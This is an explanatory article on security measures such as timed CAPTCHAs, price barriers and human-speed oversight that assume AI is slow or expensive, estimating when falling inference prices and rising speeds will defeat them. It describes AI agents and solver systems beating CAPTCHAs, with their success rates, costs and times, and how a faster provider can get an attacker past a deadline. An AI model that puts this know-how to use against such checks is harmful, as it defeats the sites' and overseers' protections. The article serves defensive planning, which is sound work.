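# Security measures that assume AI is slow or expensive, and when they stop working

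## How a safeguard can depend on AI being slow or expensive

Many computer security measures make an attack slow or expensive rather than impossible. They work only if the attacker runs out of time or money before succeeding. Designers built many of them when automated attackers were simple scripts. AI models that can read, write, speak and operate a web browser change what an automated attacker can do in a minute or for a dollar.

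For example, a website that offers free accounts might give each newcomer two minutes to solve a CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), a puzzle such as typing a row of warped letters. Two minutes is generous for a person. hCaptcha, a company that supplies these puzzles, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a typical visitor's session takes three to ten seconds. The time limit makes the puzzle a test of speed as well as skill. A program that solves every puzzle correctly but takes three minutes gets no accounts, and cutting that time to one minute would let its operator open any number of them, even though the program is no more skilled.

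### Deadlines, price barriers and pace

The assumption that AI is slow or expensive takes three forms.

A deadline works as a safeguard only if the attacker cannot answer in time. The sign-up puzzle has one, and so does a phone call in which a bank clerk asks an unexpected question and listens for a pause. If attackers get faster, the deadline can't be tightened much, because honest people have to meet it too and the slowest of them will still need as long as before. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that people needed 31 seconds on average in tests of a new set of puzzles, so a limit of 20 seconds would probably shut out many real customers.

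A price barrier relies on attempts costing an attacker more than they earn. If a fake account costs twenty cents to open and sells for ten, opening accounts to sell loses money, however easy the work is. Earnings have to be compared with the cost per success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. An attempt that costs one cent and works one time in fifty costs fifty cents per success. The barrier is also limited by the cheapest method available to the attacker, and attackers have long been able to pay people to solve puzzles. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the solving service 2Captcha, which has human workers behind its software, charges $1.00 to $2.99 per thousand for one common type of puzzle. That is less than a third of a cent each, so the puzzle never protected anything an attacker could sell for much more.

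A pace assumption is the assumption that events unfold slowly enough for people to step in. A company whose staff read security alerts once an hour can stop an intruder who needs a day to reach anything valuable, but not one who needs ten minutes. Human-speed oversight is any control that needs a person to notice, judge or approve something before harm is done, and it always rests on a pace assumption. As early as 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, blamed "the very slowness of our human actions" for weakening our control of machines. He argued that control in principle means little if people can only impose it too late, according to a summary in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015).

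### What an attacker buys from a model

Most people use AI models through a chat window. A program can use the same model through a programming interface. It sends a request containing text or pictures, and the provider's computers run the trained model and send back an answer. Engineers call running the model "inference" to distinguish it from the training that produced the model.

Models read and write in tokens, units of text of roughly three quarters of an English word, so a page of 300 words comes to about 400 tokens. Providers set prices in dollars per million tokens and usually charge more for what the model writes than for what it reads. Many models also write long working notes before they answer. The customer pays for these "reasoning tokens" and has to wait for them.

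Latency is the time from sending a request to having a usable answer. It equals the wait before the model starts writing, plus the length of the answer in tokens divided by the output speed, the number of tokens the model writes per second. An agent, meaning a model that operates a browser or other software by itself, has to look at the screen, decide, click and look again, so it may need dozens of requests for one puzzle, and their latencies add up.

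In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash used an average of about 18,500 reasoning tokens at its most deliberate setting. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens and an output speed of 100 tokens per second, generating that many tokens alone would cost 3.7 cents and take 185 seconds, so the model would miss a puzzle's two-minute limit by 65 seconds. If the output speed doubled, the same model would finish in about 93 seconds and get the account.

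A safeguard's margin measures how close it is to this point. The margin is the attacker's time or cost divided by the lowest value at which the safeguard still works, so the safeguard fails when the margin is below 1. In the example, the margin drops from about 1.5 (185 seconds divided by 120) to about 0.8. For a price barrier, the margin is the cost per success divided by the value of a success. The safeguard's expiry date is the date on which its margin reaches 1.

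The average solving time understates the risk, because solving times vary between attempts. Suppose that at the slower speed one attempt in twenty finishes inside the two minutes, and that the website lets the attacker try again. At 3.7 cents per attempt, the attacker then gets one account for every 74 cents spent, on average. In practice, the deadline has become a fairly low price barrier. Running a hundred copies of the model in parallel gives the attacker a hundred attempts in the time of one, although each answer still takes as long as before.

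The usual defense against that kind of repetition is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests one account, address or device may make in a given time. Websites set these caps for their visitors, and AI providers set them for their customers, which also slows an attacker who rents a model. But an attacker can spread the requests over more accounts or addresses, so in practice a rate limit makes the attacker pay for those. The providers' caps also do not apply to anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files anybody can download and use outside its developer's monitoring and limits.

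### Charging computers, then testing them

The idea of protecting something by requiring a little work for each use is older than the web puzzle. In 1992, two IBM researchers, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, noted that sending an email to thousands of people cost almost nothing, which would "all but invite abuse" (quoted in Bitcoin Magazine). Their paper *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* proposed making the sender's computer work out a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function before the message could go through. One candidate was a square root modulo a large prime number, which takes many multiplications to find but only one to check.

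Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco's *CS 686* (2017) list the requirements for such a pricing function. It must be moderately easy to compute, and its result must be easy to verify. Computing a thousand values must also take about a thousand times as much work as computing one. If the function takes ten seconds, someone who sends twenty messages a day uses a little over three minutes of computer time and doesn't notice, while someone who sends a million needs about 116 days.

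This is a pure price barrier, and the designer can adjust how much work it requires. If computers become ten times faster, the designer picks a function that takes ten times the work. The scheme is still in use. Anubis, a tool that Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes a visitor's browser search for a number with a rare mathematical property before the page loads, as Rijo describes, and the operator can lengthen the search by making the property rarer. The browser has to do this computation whether a person or an AI agent is using it.

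The CAPTCHA came from a different problem, telling people from programs. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, gave it a theory. Its first example is a limit that failed. In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science and recorded each voter's IP address to stop repeat votes. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that got round this and voted thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

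Counting addresses had not worked, so von Ahn and colleagues proposed admitting only voters who could do something that machines could not. They defined a CAPTCHA as a test that most people pass and current computer programs fail. They also borrowed a condition from cryptography, that anyone who wrote a program to beat the test would have solved an open problem in AI research. Reading distorted text was such a problem at the time.

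### Unable, or only too slow

The formal definition behind this claim includes a time limit as well as a measure of ability. Von Ahn and colleagues call an AI problem (δ, τ)-solved if some program answers correctly with probability at least δ and runs for no longer than time τ on any instance. The problem is hard if no current program does this and AI researchers agree that such a program is difficult to find. A problem can therefore qualify as hard either because no program reaches accuracy δ at any speed or because a program that reaches δ takes longer than τ.

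The definition treats these two situations alike, but they end in different ways. If AI cannot do a task at all, that changes when somebody builds a more capable model. If AI can do the task but not quickly or cheaply enough, that can change without any model gaining new skills, because a provider installs faster chips, rewrites the software that serves the model, or cuts its prices to match a competitor. Security teams may follow news of what models can newly do, but the people responsible for a sign-up page are less likely to follow changes in price.

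Real safeguards often depend on AI being both slow and expensive, and it takes some care to see which matters more. For example, the high-reasoning models from late 2025 that Liu and colleagues tested could take between 16 and 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle, and the researchers describe this delay as "a secondary defense layer". Against a two-minute limit, 16 minutes is a margin of 8, so an eightfold gain in speed would eliminate it.

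Speed alone would not have gotten those models past the puzzles, though. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved only 5.9% of the puzzles, and its run cost $3,122. Its scores on each puzzle type come in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests that it attempted five puzzles per type, or 135 in all. If so, the run cost about $23 per attempt and $390 per success, which is far too much to pay for a fake account.

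The two claims can also be hard to tell apart, because spending more sometimes improves accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6% of the same puzzles with almost no reasoning and 3.2% with 18,500 tokens of reasoning. If such gains continued on a task, a model's failure would show only that it couldn't do the task on that budget. Here the gains leveled off early, which is decent evidence that the puzzles were at the time protected mainly by the models' inability to solve them.

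How a safeguard can be repaired also depends on whether it relied on AI being unreliable or slow. A cryptographer who fears that an opponent can break a 1,024-bit key can switch to 2,048 bits, but von Ahn and colleagues point out that AI puzzles have no equivalent setting. They suggest repetition instead. If the best program passes one time in ten, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chances to one in a hundred. Repetition works against an unreliable solver but does very little against one that was always accurate and has now become fast, because each new puzzle allows another two minutes, and honest visitors have to complete every puzzle too.

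### Why the assumption is seldom written down

In 1997 the search engine AltaVista added a puzzle made of distorted characters to the page where anyone could submit a web address for indexing. The patent that Mark Lillibridge and three colleagues filed the next year, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, bases the puzzle's length on the processing power of available computers and the time the solver has. The inventors judged that eight characters and five minutes seemed sufficient "at this time", which allowed for the requirement to change as computers got faster. With 26 letters and ten digits, there are about 2.8 trillion eight-character strings, so a program guessing blindly would have to try more than nine billion a second to get through them all in five minutes.

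Few designers state precisely how slow or expensive they assume AI to be. Von Ahn and colleagues credited much of the success of modern cryptography to stating assumptions precisely, so that others can attack them, and remarked that people rarely state AI problems that way. The time limits that designers do publish often serve another purpose. Google's *Verifying the user's response* gives website developers two minutes to check the proof that a visitor has passed its reCAPTCHA test. That period starts after the visitor has finished, and together with a rule that each proof works only once, it stops people from reusing old proofs. The limit was not always easy to find. Droz (2016), in *challenge validity duration*, asked on a developers' forum whether a proof lasted ten minutes or six hours, having found nothing in the documentation. hCaptcha notifies a website when a displayed puzzle times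 out unanswered, so solving deadlines exist too, but a developer can't learn from a timeout alone which attackers it should exclude.

Part of the problem is that people may design a defence before describing the threat. The textbook chapter *Schneider on Security* cautions against this because the defence may resist the wrong adversary. A designer who never describes the attacker has no reason to record how fast the attacker is. And when a safeguard is new, attackers are often so much slower than they would need to be to defeat it that their exact speed seems not to matter.

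In other cases nobody designed the safeguard, so no document recorded it. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions in 2023 because so many came from AI. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), argue that the magazine, like courts, newspapers and academic journals, had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much arrived. The effort required had kept the volume low enough for human readers to manage. Once AI removed most of that effort, submissions could arrive faster than people could read them.

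Even an assumption that engineers made deliberately can be forgotten if the world changes slowly. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, traces a wave of bank card fraud in the Netherlands in 1993 to two assumptions from the early 1980s. Engineers assumed that the data on a card's magnetic strip was not secret, and that only trustworthy equipment, such as a cash machine or a bank clerk's terminal, would read it. Banks then added security codes to the strip, and shops of every kind installed card readers. Both changes happened so gradually, Anderson writes, that "the industry didn't see the problem coming". At a filling station near Utrecht, an employee tapped the line from the card reader and watched customers type their PINs.

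## How fast AI is getting cheaper and quicker

Estimating roughly when a safeguard will stop working requires knowing its current margin and how fast that margin is shrinking. The margin differs between safeguards, while the rate depends mostly on the AI industry. Published estimates of the rate range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, and much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things.

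### From a margin to a date

Suppose that a safeguard's margin is M, and that the attacker's cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the margin is M / g^t, which reaches 1 when g^t equals M. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

years left = ln(M) / ln(g)

For example, if a fake account costs an attacker $2 in model fees and sells for 20 cents, the margin is 10. If the fees fall fivefold a year, the barrier will last ln(10) / ln(5), or about 1.4 years. The table shows how many years the barrier will last at other margins and rates.

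| Margin today | Falls 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Because the time until a measure fails depends on the logarithm of its margin, a mistake about the margin has a fairly small effect. If costs fall tenfold a year, a designer who estimates a margin of 100 when it is really 10 will be wrong by only one year. A mistake about how fast costs fall can matter much more. A margin of 100 lasts about eleven years if costs fall 1.5-fold a year, but only two years if they fall tenfold.

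The formula applies only once some model can do the task at some price, because before that there is no margin to shrink. It also requires the value of a success to stay fixed. If attackers' costs fall fivefold in a year but the resale price of a fake account halves, the margin shrinks only 2.5-fold. Finally, g must include every change in the cost per success. If token prices fall fivefold while the share of attempts that succeed doubles, the cost per success falls tenfold.

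### What the price studies measured

An attacker who needs a certain level of skill can use the cheapest model that has it, so the figure to track is the fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which anyone sells that level of performance. New models can lower this price quickly even if no provider changes the price of an existing one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how fast the price of reaching a given level of performance fell on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or comparisons. It calculated a single price for each model by assuming three input tokens for every output token. It then chose score levels on each benchmark and listed every model that reached a level for a lower price than all earlier models. One such level was GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens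 in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored higher for 12 cents per million. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the listed prices over that period gives a fall of about 40-fold a year.

Epoch found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Judging by the fitted prices, one of the slowest trends is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a coding test, where the price fell from $3.25 to 12 cents over eighteen months. The fastest is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents. That trend is based on only four models, released within seven months of each other, and the 900-fold figure extrapolates it to a full year. The largest drop in the data, for matching GPT-3's score on a general knowledge test, was about 860-fold and took almost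 three years, from November 2021 to October 2024.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a much lower rate, a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. They priced whole tests instead of single tokens, multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by what those tokens cost at the time. Then they fitted the equation

log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (model's score) + β₂ × (time) + error

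with the score on a logistic scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the rate at which the log price changes over time between models with equal scores. In their main analysis the researchers kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. With every model included, the estimated price declines were smaller by almost a factor of two.

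Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate technical progress from price competition. They looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so no host can charge much more than the computers cost to run. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they found a remaining price decline of about 3-fold a year. They attribute this decline to better algorithms, meaning models and serving software that need less computation for the same result.

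They give three reasons why their estimate is so far below Epoch's. The first is that they count all the tokens. A reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer, which is why Epoch left such models out. But token counts make less difference among older models. When Epoch checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the test, the largest gap was between 200-fold and 400-fold a year.

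Another reason Gundlach and colleagues give is that their price data start in April 2024, after the steep early falls of a new technology. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that prices fell faster over time. When Epoch excluded data from before January 2024, its median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. The end date may matter more than the start. Epoch's data stop in February 2025, soon after a year of heavy price cutting, while Gundlach and colleagues followed prices into the autumn of 2025. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, which makes a chance result from four data points less likely.

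A third study, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), appears to contradict both. It sorted models into three tiers by list price and estimated how long prices in each tier took to halve. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (under 50 cents per million input tokens) and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models, which are yearly falls of only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold. The estimate for flagship models (over $5) was 3.59 years, but time explained just 3% of the variation in their prices, so the data show no clear trend.

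The tiers explain most of the gap. A model whose price falls from $6 to $4 drops out of the flagship tier, which by definition contains only expensive models. Du's tiers therefore show what people pay for whatever counts as a flagship or economy model at the time, even as quality rises. At equal quality, Du estimates that costs fell 99.3% from early 2023 to late 2025, or about 6-fold a year, which is within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found. Du's data also support the idea that 2024 was unusual. An index of quality per dollar rose about fourfold that year, when the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a price war, and only 3.5% the next year.

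For a price barrier, 5- to 10-fold a year is a reasonable central range, with 3-fold as a slow case. Epoch AI has since lowered its own estimate to "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year, in an article on the cost of running models. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

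The rate also seems to depend on how new the ability is. Gundlach and colleagues found prices falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If a new ability gets cheaper quickly at first and then more slowly, assuming a constant rate will either underestimate or overestimate how long a safeguard lasts. For example, if costs fall 30-fold in the first year and 3-fold a year after that, a safeguard with a margin of 100 lasts about 2.1 years. Using only the first year's rate would give 1.4 years, and using only the later rate would give 4.2.

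### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, tracks chips, data centers and training but not the price of inference. The evidence for recent months comes from individual announcements, several from OpenAI.

On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation, by roughly 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). That brought the three-week-old model down to 20 cents for a million tokens of input and $1.20 for a million of output, so the old prices must have been about $1 and $6. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, came out on September 22 at 10 cents and 50 cents and scores better on benchmarks, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). In under three months, output tokens of at least equal quality had become about twelve times cheaper.

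Converting that to a yearly rate would give a factor of more than 100,000, which is no use as a forecast. Prices change in steps, when a provider releases a model or responds to a competitor, and one step can equal a year or more of the average trend. An expiry date from the formula is therefore best read as the middle of a fairly wide range of dates.

A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* described a model that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, at coding, operating a computer and professional work. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's $10 and $50. Astra was less than a month old, so anyone who had assumed that its skills would stay expensive for a year would have been wrong, at least for tasks where a near match is good enough.

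OpenAI credits the price cuts to more efficient serving. Axios also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The cause matters for forecasting because a company can give up profit to keep customers only until the profit runs out, while efficiency can keep improving. Epoch considered whether shrinking profit margins explained the earlier price falls and found no clear evidence that they did. Gundlach and colleagues did find one sudden price drop among closed models with mid-range scores, which open-weight models did not share, and they suspect competition caused it.

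### Speed

None of these studies measured how quickly models answer, and no comparable yearly rate exists for output speed. This makes it harder to forecast when security measures based on deadlines will stop working than when those based on price will. Measured speeds differ very widely between services on the same day.

In May 2026, Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips the size of a dinner plate, began offering the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to business customers (Cerebras, 2026). Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, measured the Cerebras service at 981 output tokens per second. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest service offering the same model, which ran it on GPUs (the graphics processors that most AI companies use), and 23 times as fast as the median one. These ratios imply speeds of about 146 and 43 tokens per second for the other two.

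The difference comes from where the chips keep the model. To write one token, the hardware has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A GPU stores most of them in separate memory and fetches them again for each token, so the transfer speed limits how fast it can write. Cerebras keeps the weights in memory on the chips themselves, spread across several large chips. It also uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together.

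Getting fast output used to mean accepting a weaker model. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Cerebras could run gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model much smaller than the leading models, at around 3,000 tokens per second. The leading models were still slow in mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 generated about 60 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis figures quoted by Cerebras, and Google's lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash generated 181.

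OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 13, 2026) announced a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, on Cerebras hardware. The tier generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. At 750 tokens per second, the 18,500 reasoning tokens in the earlier puzzle example would take about 25 seconds, compared with 185 seconds at 100 tokens per second.

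OpenAI admitted only selected customers to the preview. Seven weeks later, on October 1, it released an Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra through its API. This version runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times Astra's standard speed (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*), so very fast service for a top model no longer depends on one unusual kind of chip. Some of the gain came from OpenAI using its own models to improve the software that runs inference on the GPUs.

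Customers can also buy smaller amounts of extra speed. When OpenAI cut its prices in July, it introduced a Fast mode that ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Fast mode at double the standard rate and two slower services, Batch and Flex, at half of it, so the price of the same model varies fourfold depending on how long the customer will wait. An attacker will choose the slow service if the barrier is price and the fast one if it is a deadline. Few can get the lowest price and the highest speed together, so a safeguard that can be beaten only with both is stronger than its separate margins suggest. The price studies track the cheapest offers, and the rates of decline they report may not hold for the fastest services.

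### What faster chips leave untouched

Output speed is only one part of latency. An agent working in a browser also has to wait for pages and tools, so for each step

latency = time to first token + (tokens written / output speed) + time spent on pages and tools

The time to first token includes any time spent in a queue and the time the model takes to read its input. The last term covers the time spent waiting for a page to load, a file to download or another company's server to respond, which a faster AI chip doesn't shorten.

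Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to fill in a form. At each step it waits one second for the first token, writes 300 tokens, and then waits two seconds for the page to load. At 60 tokens per second, the writing takes five seconds per step, and the whole job takes 160 seconds. At 750 tokens per second, the writing takes 0.4 seconds per step, and the job takes 68 seconds. The job finishes only 2.4 times as fast even though the model writes 12.5 times as fast, because the waits add up to 60 seconds at any writing speed.

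Real tasks can speed up more than that. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports a test on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, in which Ultrafast mode finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. If the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the original time went on steps that did not speed up, and a faster chip alone could never make the tasks more than about nine times as fast. The 12% is a guess, because 14 is the maximum speedup and Cerebras doesn't give the average. If the average was 10, the share was about 9%. Cerebras sells the hardware and ran the test itself. GDPval tasks also involve a lot of writing, so work that consists mostly of clicking through slow websites would probably gain less.

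This changes the expiry formula for deadlines, because faster output shortens only the writing time, which has to fit into whatever the other two terms leave over. The agent above spends 60 seconds waiting and 100 seconds writing. To meet a deadline of 90 seconds, it has to cut its writing time to 30 seconds, so the margin is 100 / 30, or about 3.3. If output speed doubled every year, the safeguard would last about 21 months. The simple margin of 160 / 90, or about 1.8, would put it at only ten months. With a deadline of 50 seconds, faster writing alone would never be enough, because the waiting takes longer than that.

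Changes in how the agent works can also shorten the waiting time. A more capable model may need fewer steps. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, describes a feature that lets the model keep reasoning, or use a second tool, while the first tool is still running, so the delays overlap. A deadline that an agent misses only because websites are slow may also stop working if somebody speeds up the websites, which the designer can't control.

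Some of an attacker's costs don't fall as AI gets cheaper. If opening an account costs 10 cents in model fees and 5 cents for a phone number, and the account sells for 10 cents, the model fees have to fall by half before the attacker breaks even. If the phone number costs 12 cents, the attacker loses money even with free AI.

### Changing supplier

When Cerebras announced its Kimi service, it compared its speed with that of the official Kimi service on a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 tokens of output, with the model free to reason in between. The official service took 163.7 seconds and Cerebras took 5.6 seconds, which is about 29 times as fast.

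At 981 tokens per second, the 500-token answer took Cerebras only about half a second of the 5.6 seconds. Most of the remaining time went to reading the input and reasoning. Cerebras could have written at most about 5,500 tokens in the full 5.6 seconds. If the official service wrote a similar number, its speed was roughly 34 tokens per second.

Suppose that a safeguard gives people 30 seconds to respond, and that an attacker needs an answer of this kind to get through. For a customer of the official service, the margin is 163.7 / 30, or about 5.5. If output speeds doubled every year and the whole delay shrank with them, then by the formula the safeguard would last almost two and a half years. It has already failed against a customer of Cerebras, for whom the margin is 0.19. Switching to Cerebras requires no scientific progress and brings as much speed as nearly five years of such doubling.

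At that date, switching to Cerebras was harder than it sounds. The company offered only trials for business customers, and Artificial Analysis measured its speed on a private connection, so an attacker would have needed a business account, real or stolen. But the next-fastest service, at about 146 tokens per second, would probably have taken 30 to 40 seconds for the same request, and a slightly shorter chain of reasoning would have brought that within the limit.

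A designer who tests a deadline against one provider's standard service measures only that service's speed, and an attacker may use a faster one. The designer has to base the margin on the fastest service that can run a capable enough model, and should measure it again whenever a faster service becomes available.

### What could slow the trends

One reason to expect slower change is that people now use so many tokens. Although reaching a given benchmark score gets cheaper every year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models had stayed flat or risen, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Testing some models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, now costs thousands of dollars. Agents add to the cost because each of their requests often includes the whole history of the task.

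How much that helps a defender depends on how capable a model the attack needs. If a model from two years ago could already do the job, the attacker has no reason to pay for longer reasoning and gets the full benefit of falling prices. If only the newest agents can do it, the attack may stay expensive for a while. Even then, the number of tokens needed can fall, as it did on FrontierMath.

Flagship prices are a similar reason for caution. With Epoch's weighting of three input tokens to one output token, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra costs $20. That is a 47% drop in three and a half years, close to Du's half-life for flagships. Prices did not fall steadily in between. GPT-4o launched at $7.50 in 2024, and OpenAI has charged $150 per million input tokens alone for o1-pro.

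Token prices alone don't determine what a task costs, however, and estimates for Astra differ. OpenAI says in its developer guide that Astra's estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models in several evaluations because it used far fewer output tokens. MindStudio, a software vendor, cites an estimate by Artificial Analysis that a task costs about 75% more on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when both use maximum reasoning effort. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, the two cost about the same and Astra scored two points higher, according to a passage quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The cost per success has to be measured in trials of the task itself.

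Some of the forces behind the price falls may also run out. Epoch's dashboard puts the growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying this by the threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms gives about 4.5-fold a year from technical progress. Any faster fall in prices presumably comes from competition, which cannot push prices below cost for long. If algorithms also stopped improving, hardware alone would lower prices 1.5-fold a year, which is a useful lower limit. At that rate, a 100-fold margin would last eleven years instead of two or three. The 2026 data show no sign that algorithmic progress is stopping, and OpenAI's use of its models to speed up its own inference software suggests that it may continue for some time.

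Hardware has also improved unevenly. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A safeguard that seems stable for a year may be holding only because the next generation of chips hasn't arrived.

Scarce computing capacity could hold back speed more than price. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, the sign-up page for the August preview, said that "capacity is limited" and that the company would choose customers by the kind of work they had. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch, down from about sixfold in 2023. A large data center takes about two years to build. If demand grows faster than capacity and efficiency together, providers can ration their fastest tiers or stop cutting prices.

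Scarcity would slow down a company that wants to run millions of agents all day, but it gives less protection against an attacker who needs a few thousand fast answers. So far, it also hasn't kept fast service restricted for long. OpenAI moved Astra from a preview for selected customers to general access in seven weeks. An attacker can also run an open-weight model on a few rented GPUs without waiting for a provider's approval, though the answers will come more slowly than from the fastest commercial services.

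## Timed puzzles that tell people from bots

Many of the picture puzzles on sign-up pages no longer keep AI models out. Liu and colleagues tested some existing types on models from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked them to pick out an animal. Success rates reached 80% to 90% even on "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two squares of a grid to complete a row of matching symbols. Such puzzles break down into small steps that a model can check as it goes. It reads the grid, lists the possible swaps, finds the one that completes a row and clicks the two squares.

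Website operators can still hope that solving a puzzle is too slow or too expensive for a model, or they can look for puzzles that models get wrong.

### Ordinary puzzles

In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy, delay and cost of seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types, some from real websites and some synthetic. Given only the instruction a human visitor would see, the models solved an average of 42.3% on the first try. GPT-5, the strongest, solved 59.4%.

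Websites usually allow several tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that passes 40% of the time gets through within three tries 78% of the time, and one that passes 60% of the time gets through 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues treat a puzzle type as broken if the models' average is above 40%, and eleven of the 18 types were. On those types GPT-5 took some tens of seconds and cost less than ten cents per success. The costs leave out any reasoning tokens that the providers did not report, so the true figures may be higher.

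Six puzzle types remained hard for AI, with average success rates below 20%. The table shows GPT-5's results on them, first with only a carefully worded instruction, then with two solved examples added. The times come from the runs with examples.

| Puzzle | Task | Solved at first try | Solved with two examples | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click_Order | Click icons in a given order | 10% | 25% | 31 |
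| Dice_Count | Add up the dice in a picture | 0% | 0% | 92 |
| Patch_Select | Mark the squares that contain an object | 30% | 0% | 14 |
| Pick_Area | Click the largest region | 20% | 0% | 39 |
| Place_Dot | Mark the end of a car's route | 15% | 0% | 39 |
| Rotation_Match | Turn an object to face a given way | 0% | 50% | 46 |

All these times are under two minutes, so a two-minute limit would have added little protection even here. GPT-5 mostly answered in time but got the answer wrong, and faster chips would not have corrected its mistakes. It added one set of dice up to 92 when the total was 69. On a Place_Dot puzzle, it described the route correctly and then clicked more than 700 pixels from its end.

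Some types had only ten puzzles, so the percentages are rough. Still, the score on Rotation_Match rose from zero to half after two examples, which suggests that a low score can be easy to raise.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a puzzle type that AI could already solve. Instead of choosing the square with the right animal, the visitor had to click within 15 pixels of each of the animal's visible eyes. GPT-5's pass rate fell from over 95% to zero. But an attacker can choose the model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 23.3% of the time, which gives it a 55% chance of passing within three tries. The researchers did not test the new version on people, so it is unclear how many honest visitors would miss an eye on a phone screen.

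Other researchers have built systems specifically to solve CAPTCHAs. Halligan (Teoh and colleagues, 2025) runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and solved 60.7% of puzzles from 26 families. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) report that it took a median of 21.8 seconds and cost $2.40 per hundred solutions. Oedipus, by Deng and colleagues, splits harder reasoning puzzles into simpler steps before querying a model. Its success rate averaged 63.5%, but it took more than 100 seconds per puzzle and cost $3 to $13 per hundred.

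Paid human solvers charge about 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle and get 80% to 90% right, according to measurements that Wang and colleagues cite. At 2.4 cents, Halligan was therefore only slightly too expensive to compete. If its costs fell five- to tenfold a year, it would match the price of a one-cent human solver within five to seven months.

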